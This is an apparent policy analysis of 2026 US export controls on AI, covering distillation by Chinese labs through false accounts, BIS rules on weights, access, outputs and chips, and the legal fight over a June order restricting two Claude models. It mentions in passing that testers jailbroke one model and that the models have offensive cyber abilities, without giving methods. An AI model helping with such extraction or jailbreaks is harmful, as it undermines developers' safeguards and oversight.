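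If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the Alibaba campaign would have produced about 58 billion tokens. That would be less than 1 per cent of the ten trillion or more that developers commonly use for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Distilled answers are more useful for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model how to carry out particular tasks. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made the same distinction to Voice of America. He expected action against distillation to affect interim releases soonest, and limits on computing power to affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

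On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies also said that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the extraction and that distillation was "the core" of the companies' strategy, Caixin Global (2026) reported.

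### How the accused companies and Chinese officials replied

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations. According to Lin, Moonshot has since told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of design changes, not distillation. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific.

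Distillation is a common and legal technique, and Anthropic says laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The complaint is about false accounts and broken contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

The evidence that the campaigns took place is fairly good, but how much they helped is a separate question. Anthropic says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced other accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It did not publish the underlying records in its post. Other American developers and three US agencies have made similar accusations, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data.

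The evidence on how much distillation helped is weaker. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Training the same model with and without answers from American models would test this directly, but only the Chinese developers could do that for their flagship models.

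Anthropic supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in how much progress is attributed to distillation. It argues that people mistake progress made through distillation for proof that the controls have failed, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. This may be right, but if distillation does explain much of the progress, the controls have also left open a cheap way around them.

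### What would make distillation harder

Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese companies, but it says they used tens of thousands of false accounts to get access. Most practical measures therefore try to detect copying or make the answers less useful for copying the model.

Anthropic says it has built classifiers that look for distillation across many accounts, shares technical clues with other laboratories and cloud companies, and vets applicants for educational and research accounts more carefully. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October the company also stopped users from editing conversation records in ways that could draw out a model's reasoning. Written-out reasoning is valuable training material because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. The restriction also gives honest developers less control over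 how they use the model.

In April, the White House promised to share intelligence about distillation with companies and develop best practices against it (New Kerala, *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms*, 2026). Uren doubted that the plan would worry Chinese labs (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Trump's June memorandum also lists distillation among the threats that agencies should help companies address.

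In July Treasury Secretary Bessent went further and wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for large, covert campaigns. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not added any company to it over distillation. Listing a company can cut off its legal supply of American chips, but does not close the false accounts it uses. Z.ai was already on the list when the three agencies accused it in September.

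Members of Congress have proposed both penalties and standards. Hansen supports House bill 8283, which she calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and Entity List designations for the laboratories involved. She argues that these measures would give the United States time to develop its own models safely. A joint November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China also recommended penalizing illicit extraction and sharing more information about threats.

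Two House members, one from each party, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in October. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to work with companies on defining distillation attacks and on voluntary standards for detecting them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). Distillation attacks will be difficult to define. Anthropic's example of a suspicious prompt is a request for careful data analysis. That request would be harmless from one customer, and Anthropic counts it as an attack only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. A definition based on volume alone would also catch large businesses that send similar requests all day. A workable definition would also have to consider false identities and how the sender uses the answers, which the provider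 usually cannot see.

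## Choosing what the control covers

A rule that covers only model weights does not restrict distillation, so policymakers have to decide what a control should cover. American officials have tried controlling weights, use of a model over a network, and computing power. Existing law also covers sharing controlled technology with foreign staff, and it may cover some of a model's answers.

### Weights

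According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 4E091, the entry for model weights in the January 2025 rule, initially covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more. Researchers usually estimate the number of operations with the formula

operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

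BIS let the threshold rise as open models improved. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt. A Chinese developer could therefore loosen the American control by publishing a stronger model.

The exemption also covered models that companies built from open weights, as long as the additional training stayed within a limit. According to National Law Review, that limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. Without it, a company could have taken a small open model, trained it far more and claimed the result was exempt.

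In the text that AGORA reproduces, BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies produced in data centres with controlled chips. For example, an Indian developer that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in Mumbai would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Dubai.

But BIS did not try to stop foreigners from using the models. Its conditions for approved foreign data centres said that API access and renting out chips to run finished models were "not prohibited". The government would prohibit them only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

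A control on weights is therefore best suited to stopping a foreign company from getting its own copy of a model, or keeping copies abroad well guarded. It does nothing about jailbreaks or about thefts inside the United States. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations also misses smaller models that a developer has made dangerous through distillation or specialised training.

BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, along with the provision on foreign-made weights. The control list no longer has an entry written for model weights, so a company sending a closed model abroad mainly has to check the general rules on dangerous users and uses, and any letter BIS has sent the company.

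The repealing rule still mentions models, but as a reason to control chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes its preamble, in which BIS says the new licence requirement can apply when a data centre serves a customer who trains models for, or provides them to, a company from China or another D:5 country. Suppose a Brazilian firm rents several thousand chips in Norway to run its own model and sells access to a carmaker in Shanghai. Whoever supplies the chips might need a licence, although it is unclear whether the requirement would cover all the chips or only the share that serves the carmaker. An American provider that served the same carmaker from Virginia would apparently be outside the rule, because its chips never left the United States.

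### Use of a model over a network

The June order to Anthropic depended on the idea that letting a foreigner use a model online is an export. BIS had told cloud companies nearly the opposite for 17 years.

In its first opinion on renting out computing capacity, BIS (2009) told a company that the EAR did not cover the service itself. It also said that the customer, not the provider, was responsible for exporting any data the computing produced, and that the provider did not have to ask customers their nationality. Cloud companies therefore had little reason to build a quick way to check nationality, which may partly explain why Anthropic did not have one for its users in June.

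BIS issued a second opinion in January 2011 about foreign employees who maintain a cloud provider's servers. Nixon Peabody (2011) told clients that employing such staff did not make the provider a "deemed exporter" of its customers' data. The law firm also warned that the two opinions covered a limited range of situations and left customers responsible for compliance.

The third opinion comes closest to the case of an AI model. A company had asked about an online store whose customers use programs on a server without downloading them. Could some foreign governments use encryption software this way without the licence normally needed for them to receive it? BIS said in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that they could, because no software was exported, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

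DeButts (2014) concluded that the three opinions together showed how companies could legally provide cloud services across borders without export authorisation. This was reasonable for ordinary software, but BIS's remark about technology makes it less certain for a model that can explain how to build something.

Lutnick's letter treated API access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a "release" of controlled technology. According to an article on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated access to a model as an export.

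Mayer Brown's main objection concerns the legal meaning of "technology". ECRA defines it as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, and the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary. The EAR's definition contains the word "models", but Mayer Brown notes that this wording dates to at least 1996, so it can hardly have been written with AI models in mind.

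The government could reply that the old opinions concerned a different kind of service. In 2009 the cloud company said that it could not see what program its customer was running, and the customer supplied the data. An AI provider's own model writes the answer, and the provider can inspect it. This difference is a good reason not to apply the 2009 opinion automatically to AI. But it is a much stronger reason to control answers that contain dangerous technical information than to control every use of the model, since a user in Toronto who asks Fable to shorten an email receives no technology in any ordinary sense.

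The US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would avoid this argument by letting BIS regulate remote access separately from exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to access an item in a different location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The act could therefore cover a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco who uses a server in Virginia, but not an American who uses the same server from Paris.

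The bill would probably cover closed AI models, because their weights are items under the EAR and using a model is a natural example of remote access to it. It also covers access on a "negligent" basis, so a provider that was careless about checking its customers might face civil penalties, although the bill leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged. Before BIS issued regulations, the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional committees what risk the regulations addressed, how they addressed it, and what they might cost the economy, but the committees could not veto them.

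The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) notes that all the opponents were Republicans. The Senate sent it to its banking committee and had not passed it by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. WilmerHale reports that BIS had lobbied for the bill. This lobbying weakens the claim that BIS already has the power, though an agency may also ask Congress for a clear law because it expects to be sued.

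A different bill on remote access is closer to becoming law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act includes measures to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Eastland says the act's ban on chip sales would last at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised version as a permanent ban on both sales and remote access. In either form, the remote-access provisions concern chips, so they would not settle whether BIS can restrict the use of a model.

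Controlling access works when a foreign user misuses or distils a hosted model, and it can take effect within hours. It does not affect Americans or anyone with stolen weights, and foreign users can evade it with false accounts. A lighter approach would help providers report suspicious customers. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a bill, proposed by two House members in June, that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of rented computing power to the Commerce Department. A similar arrangement for AI models would not restrict ordinary foreign users.

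### Answers that are themselves controlled

An article in Homeland Security News Wire argues that a model's answers can sometimes be export-controlled technology, or "technical data", the corresponding term in the rules for weapons. This has to be judged one transaction at a time. Under the EAR, someone would have to ask roughly the following about each answer:

1. Does it contain information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item?
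2. Is that information unpublished?
3. Is the recipient abroad, or a foreign person in the United States?
4. Does that information need a licence for that destination or recipient?

The answer to the first question is almost certainly no when a user in Tehran asks a model to fix a payroll program. But if the model gives that user an unpublished method for making a controlled missile part, all four answers could be yes, and the provider may have exported technology that no one at the company has read.

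It is much harder to decide whether export controls cover an AI answer than whether they cover a document. A model may combine facts from ten public papers into instructions that nobody has written down before, and those instructions may be exactly what a weapons programme lacked. An engineer can normally have a blueprint checked against the export rules before sending it abroad, but a provider would have to check millions of new answers as the model writes them. The provider's classifiers are designed to detect dangerous content, not export-controlled information.

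Controlling a model's answers most directly addresses the fear that it will reveal something dangerous. This would leave harmless uses alone, and a jailbreak would matter only if it produced controlled information. But the control would not stop the model from giving a missile design to an American in Ohio, because a release to an American inside the United States is not an export. It would also do little to prevent distillation, because someone copying a model this way mostly collects answers about ordinary code and reasoning, which no export rule covers.

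It also fits poorly with the technique that Amazon's researchers reported, because Fable was describing flaws in code the user had supplied. Under the 2009 opinion, the user would be responsible for exporting data derived from their own material. A list of flaws in a public program may also be hard to classify as information required to develop or produce a controlled item, although working attack code might qualify. Mayer Brown suggests that the letter could be read narrowly, as an attempt to address the models' offensive output rather than a claim of authority over AI models generally. The order still blocked every answer, including harmless ones.

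American law can also restrict dangerous help without treating it as an export. In the 2009 opinion, BIS noted that a US person needs a licence for any service that they know will directly help someone make or use chemical or biological weapons, anywhere in the world. A similar rule covers help with missiles in certain countries. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider that saw strong signs of a weapons project and kept the account open could violate the rule even if nothing it sent was on the control list. The rule covers only customers whose weapons work the provider knows about, and the provider would learn of that work by monitoring accounts.

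### Foreign staff

Deemed-export rules are relevant to insider theft, but they can restrict a large share of a laboratory's staff. In the 2025 rule, BIS exempted the permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 listed allies from the deemed-export requirement for weights. The exemption depended on the employer, not the employee's nationality. An Indian engineer employed permanently at an American laboratory needed no licence under this provision, while a Canadian working in the United States for an Indian company might have needed one. In June 2026 Lutnick instead based the restriction on nationality, and for two weeks he made no exception for Anthropic's own employees.

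A deemed-export rule can miss many of the people who are able to copy a model's weights. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 700 were born abroad, the highest share that Graylin and Rosenwasser report. If half of those 700 are now citizens or permanent residents, and so exempt, the rule applies to the other 350. If 60 of the 1,000 staff can copy the weights, and they have the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the rule covers only 21 of them, while restricting 329 people who cannot copy the weights. A rule requiring checks on everyone with that access would cover all 60.

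The article in Homeland Security News Wire, which favours such checks by role, also raises a problem that even careful control of the weights would not solve. Before releasing a model, laboratories test whether it can help with weapons or cyber attacks. If it can, its answers may reveal controlled information to the tester. A foreign tester might therefore need a licence to see those answers, even if nobody needs one to use the model.

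If officials excluded foreign testers, they would lose people who find flaws. AISI, whose staff jailbroke Fable 5, is part of the British government. A rule on staff should include a quick way to approve such testers, preferably set up before an emergency.

Trump's June memorandum offers help with vetting, which could make checks by role more useful because a company cannot search intelligence files for an engineer's contacts with a foreign intelligence service. A published framework would also need an appeals process for people who fail the checks.

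### Computing power

The November 2026 rule controls the chips that train and run models. It adds a section to the EAR, § 744.24, under which a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The same applies if such a company's ultimate parent is based there. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates for a chip roughly as

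TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can carry out about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so a common assumption is that they achieve about 40 per cent of their maximum speed. Together, 758 of them would then carry out

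758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about ten and a half years. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve this, but the model would still be obsolete before it was finished. Doing the same training in 100 days would require about 29,000 H100s, nearly 39 times the limit.

Smaller jobs are quite possible with 758 chips, as the same formula shows for a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token.

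| Training job | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the 2025 rule's threshold | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
| The 30-billion-parameter model, from scratch on 10 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 69 days |
| The same model, further training on 58 billion distilled tokens | 1.0 × 10²² | 10 hours |

The last row uses the rough estimate of how many tokens the Alibaba campaign collected from Claude. A company could train on all of them overnight without exceeding the limit, so the rule does little to stop distillation by a company that already has the answers and a reasonably good starting model.

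If BIS had only wanted to stop Chinese companies from training leading models on rented chips, it could have set a limit several times higher. A low limit provides a safety margin, since a company might try to rent 700 chips in each of 40 places. BIS partly addressed that risk by adding up the chips in "linked data centers", which share work over a network. But the rule also covers chips that run finished models for customers, which the 2025 rule largely did not restrict. The only exemption based on use is for systems that only recommend products or content and do not generate anything new.

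This suggests that the purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting almost any commercially important quantity of the chips they are not allowed to buy, which fits BIS's account of the rule. The limit does not depend on what a model can do, so the rule is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. It makes more sense as a way to preserve a technical lead.

WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, and points out that the 2025 rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence as a low-volume order, up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The two limits are not quite comparable, because the earlier exception did not apply to companies from arms-embargoed countries, which are the companies the new limit concerns.

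The rule puts most of the burden on companies that supply chips or run data centres outside the United States. They must find out who their customers are, who owns or controls those customers, and in some cases whom the customers serve. If a foreign data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a violation. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue, and comments on the rule are open until 19 January.

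Nvidia has announced a looser limit of its own, NDTV Profit reports. It will not sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A data centre that rented 1,000 of its 10,000 H100s to a Chinese developer would meet Nvidia's condition but exceed BIS's limit of about 758.

BIS attached the control to the hardware, so it did not need to declare that renting out computing power is an export. It treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for all of this. BIS has a stronger claim over chips that someone is about to ship than over chips that a foreign company bought legally years ago and now wants to rent to a new customer.

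The same design would not work well for a model that runs in the United States, because BIS would have no exported item whose use it could restrict. For the same reason, the November rule apparently does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. It also does not affect Chinese-made chips or chips Chinese companies already own. It could limit how many copies a thief with stolen weights runs on rented chips, but a few hundred chips would probably be enough for a small team of hackers.

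Against the four threats, each kind of control would achieve roughly the following if officials enforced it well.

| What the control covers | Jailbreak | Weight theft | Distillation | Misuse without a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No effect | Fewer copies abroad, and better guarded ones if the rule sets security conditions | No effect | No effect on hosted models |
| Use over a network | Keeps out foreign users whom the provider can identify | No effect | Helps if the provider can detect false accounts | Keeps out identified foreign users, but no Americans |
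| Answers | Best fit, if classifiers recognise controlled information | No effect | Little effect, since most useful answers are uncontrolled | Helps with controlled weapons information sent to foreigners |
| Foreign staff | Little effect, and may exclude useful testers | Helps against some insiders; checks by role would cover more | No effect | Affects misuse by staff only |
| Computing power | No effect | Limits large-scale use of a stolen copy on rented chips | Slows large training runs, but not further training on copied answers | Little effect |

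## Choosing the legal power and the procedure

After officials decide what to restrict, they must choose a legal instrument, which affects how soon the control takes effect, who can read it and whether anyone can challenge it. In June, Lutnick chose the fastest instrument available.

### From a private letter to an act of Congress

An is-informed letter binds a company as soon as it arrives. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has mostly used such letters for chip exports to particular foreign customers who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, and has often followed them with public restrictions. Because BIS keeps the letters private, a company's customers may have to guess at their own duties. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses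 to trace every internal tool that might pass a foreign employee's request to either model, although Commerce had not published its letter.

BIS can also act quickly and publicly by listing an item temporarily. It does this under a group of classification numbers called 0Y521, for items that no other entry covers but that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that it wants to control for foreign-policy reasons. A listing lapses after a year unless BIS renews it or moves the item to a permanent entry. In January 2020 BIS listed AI software that analyses satellite images this way, and required a licence for every destination except Canada. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, suggests that BIS could do the same for AI models once it knows which technical features concern it, so that every developer would know the threshold.

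An interim rule, such as BIS's November rule on chips, takes effect before the public has commented on it, while an ordinary rule takes effect only afterwards. Congress can also pass a statute, which lasts until Congress changes it. Officials can instead try to persuade a developer to act voluntarily, which requires no legal power but does not bind a developer who refuses.

| Instrument | Time to take effect | What the public sees | Reasons required | Review by courts |
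|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Hours | Nothing, unless someone reveals it | A finding of risk, which can stay private | Very limited |
| 0Y521 listing | Weeks | The rule and a technical description | A published explanation | Very limited |
| Interim rule | Weeks or months to write, then days | The full rule, then comments | A published explanation | Very limited |
| Rule after public comment | Many months | The draft, the comments and the final rule | An explanation that deals with the main comments | Very limited |
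| Statute | Months or years | Bills, hearings and votes | None, though members debate it in public | Constitutional claims, and any review the statute provides |
| Voluntary agreement | Days to months | Whatever the parties publish | None | Almost none, because there is no order to challenge |

Court review is similar for the first four because ECRA exempts BIS from most of the procedural law that binds other agencies. A published rule is still easier to contest in practice, since outsiders can find its mistakes and complain to Congress. The letter stays in force until BIS withdraws it, which is an odd drawback for an emergency tool, while a 0Y521 listing ends by itself.

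Officials can use these instruments one after another. After receiving a credible report, they could send a letter that expires after 14 days and use that time to write a listing that covers every model with the same ability. If the danger turned out to be small, the letter would lapse. Meanwhile, Commerce could explain what threat it is addressing, what would end the restriction, and whether other models are likely to face the same one, as Just Security asked in June, without publishing the jailbreak.

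### The two grounds in Lutnick's letter

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Section 4817(b)(1) lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Congress expressly allowed interim controls on them, such as telling a person that they need a licence. This is a good argument for the letter, because Congress evidently foresaw that a technology might become dangerous before BIS had written a rule about it. The section is also not limited to particular countries. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is a plausible emerging technology, and BIS named AI as a candidate in a public notice in 2018.

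But the power covers only technologies that the government has identified through the process in the preceding subsection. Several departments have to take part, invite public comment, and consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and how a control would affect American developers. In the 2018 notice, BIS asked for advice on how to identify such technologies, but it did not identify Fable, Mythos or any class of models like them. The government could reply that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for the whole process. But that reading would let Commerce skip the process for any control it called interim.

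Under section 744.22(b), BIS can tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This power covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS did not need an entry on the control list for either model. BIS has to find only such a risk, not prove that a foreign service has used the item. Mayer Brown, which criticises much of the letter, accepts in its Mondaq article that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave BIS a factual basis for that finding.

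It is harder to explain how a risk tied to named countries can justify a ban on foreigners everywhere. The government's best answer is that diversion usually goes through third countries. A Russian military intelligence officer would probably register from outside Russia, perhaps through a front company in Dubai or a borrowed account in Toronto, and Anthropic could not reliably check who its users were. Rozenshtein similarly thinks Commerce would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient.

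This answer does not explain why Lutnick left American citizens free to use both models, since the same officer could borrow an American's account. The regulation also refers to "specific exports", which is a strange way to describe every export to every foreign national. Even a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic had already vetted lost access, though he would pose little risk of diversion to Russia. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Because BIS wrote the section to cover the intelligence branches of armed forces, it is also a poor basis for action against ordinary criminals.

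A requirement limited to the named countries, companies owned from those countries, and accounts with concealed owners would have fitted the regulation much better. Such a requirement might also be easier to obey next time because, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. A worldwide control would fit section 4817(b)(1) better, if the government had first identified the technology. Both legal grounds also depend on the doubtful claim that using a model remotely is an export.

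### What a court could review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can normally set aside an agency's decision if the agency had no good evidence for it or did not explain it. ECRA exempts export controls from this review. People can probably still claim that the government violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Courts rarely accept the second claim when a statute limits review. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court described it as available only when an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition. ECRA gives a company a hearing before BIS can fine it, but the company would have to risk the fine to get the hearing.

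Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its software developers are Canadians who work in Canada. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington. According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside and block its enforcement in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA and the law on presidential emergency powers. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that the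 government could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion dropped its case once access returned, so the lawsuit didn't settle whether Commerce had the power it claimed. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

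Short controls can easily escape review in this way. Even an urgent motion can take weeks, and once the government lifts a control, it can argue that the case is moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, recounts how the government did this in 2021 in a long dispute over computer files for 3-D printed guns. The judge had held a hearing on whether to suspend the government's restrictions, but before he could rule, the government argued that the claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the export of the files. Judges can sometimes continue with a case if the government might impose the same control again. Legion could have made that argument, since Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the control.

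Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows what a court can learn when the government has to produce its evidence. Earlier in 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and the government submitted a record meant to justify the decision. The judge wrote, "The record is slim," in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But a divided appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government did not have to produce a comparable record for the June export order.

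### Bernstein and the encryption cases

ECRA probably leaves constitutional claims open, so a developer could argue that an export control restricts free speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government controlled many encryption programs as if they were weapons.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and in May 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that source code is protected speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. A government that requires permission to speak must provide strict safeguards, including clear standards, time limits and prompt court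 review, and the majority found that the encryption rules lacked them.

The appeals court in *Bernstein* ruled that code is speech, but withdrew the opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place, so the case did not settle the question, though people often cite it as if it had. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a judge in Washington upheld a licence requirement for a disk of encryption code, although the State Department allowed the same code to be exported in a printed book.

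A researcher who wants to publish the source code that trains a model is in much the same position as Bernstein. The free-speech argument is weaker for weights, because people don't read them to learn ideas and the *Bernstein* majority stressed that it was not ruling on all software. A developer of open-weight models could answer that other researchers study and modify the weights, so publishing them contributes to a scientific discussion.

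In June, Anthropic was selling answers from a model on machines it controlled, not publishing code or weights. It would have had to argue that the answers are speech, or that users have a right to receive them. The government would reply that it was regulating a dangerous tool, whatever ideas the tool expressed. If a judge sided with Anthropic and applied the *Bernstein* safeguards, the June order would be hard to defend, because Lutnick published no standard for granting a licence and ECRA rules out most judicial review.

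### Trusted partners and staged releases

BIS normally relaxes a control for some users through published licence exceptions, which are open to any exporter who meets the conditions. Lutnick's letter of 26 June instead came with a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5. According to Mondaq, Anthropic described them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". A water company that was not on the list had no published criteria for qualifying.

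A list of names is still a sensible emergency measure. Officials can approve 100 known organisations more quickly than they can write a test for millions of users. An approved organisation can also take responsibility for its foreign staff, so the government does not have to judge each of them. But for a control that lasts longer, BIS should publish criteria for approval. It could require each organisation to keep logs and name someone responsible for access, and BIS could promise to decide each application within ten days. This would also help foreign hospitals and software firms, which the June list left out.

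OpenAI also limited a release, apparently without receiving a letter. On the day of the Mythos exemption, it announced that it had previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. It said it had told officials about the partners' participation. HSF Kramer identifies the release as GPT-5.6 and cites reports that officials wanted time to evaluate security concerns. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said it expected to release the models more widely within weeks.

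A business excluded from OpenAI's early group had even less legal recourse than Legion, because OpenAI had made the decision and there was no public order to challenge. But the arrangement was less disruptive, since nobody lost a product they already relied on. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such cooperation can be when a developer knows that Commerce might otherwise impose an export control overnight.

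### The June executive order and its unpublished framework

OpenAI said the staged release would give it time to help develop a repeatable process under the executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. In the text published by the White House, Trump gave agencies 60 days to prepare the NSA's secret tests of cyber skills, and a voluntary framework for the models that the NSA designates as "covered frontier models". The framework would work roughly like this:

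1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is developing would be covered.
2. If so, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.
4. The partners use the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The public could wait longer than 30 days for a model, because trusted partners get access after the 30 days and before the public does. Trump set no length for that early access. Some accounts, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, describe the 30 days simply as a period before release.

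Officials and companies had disagreed about how long the government's own period should be. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Ninety days would be a large part of the four to seven months that open models take to catch up on cyber skills, though defenders could use some of that time to repair software.

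Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two new models. This was politically awkward but probably did not violate the order, because Lutnick relied on export-control powers, not that section. Anthropic could not have sued under the order anyway, since Trump stated that it creates no enforceable rights against the government.

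The framework also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers can decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that hackers might target government systems that hold sensitive details about many developers' models. The tests cover only cyber skills, so the framework might not cover a model whose main danger is that it could help someone make a pathogen.

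*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a review took place.

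No public version seems to have appeared by early December, so although at least one developer has used the government's review process, outsiders cannot tell what standard its model had to meet. The administration could keep the test questions secret, as examiners normally do, and still publish the general threshold, what happens if a model exceeds it, and the deadlines.

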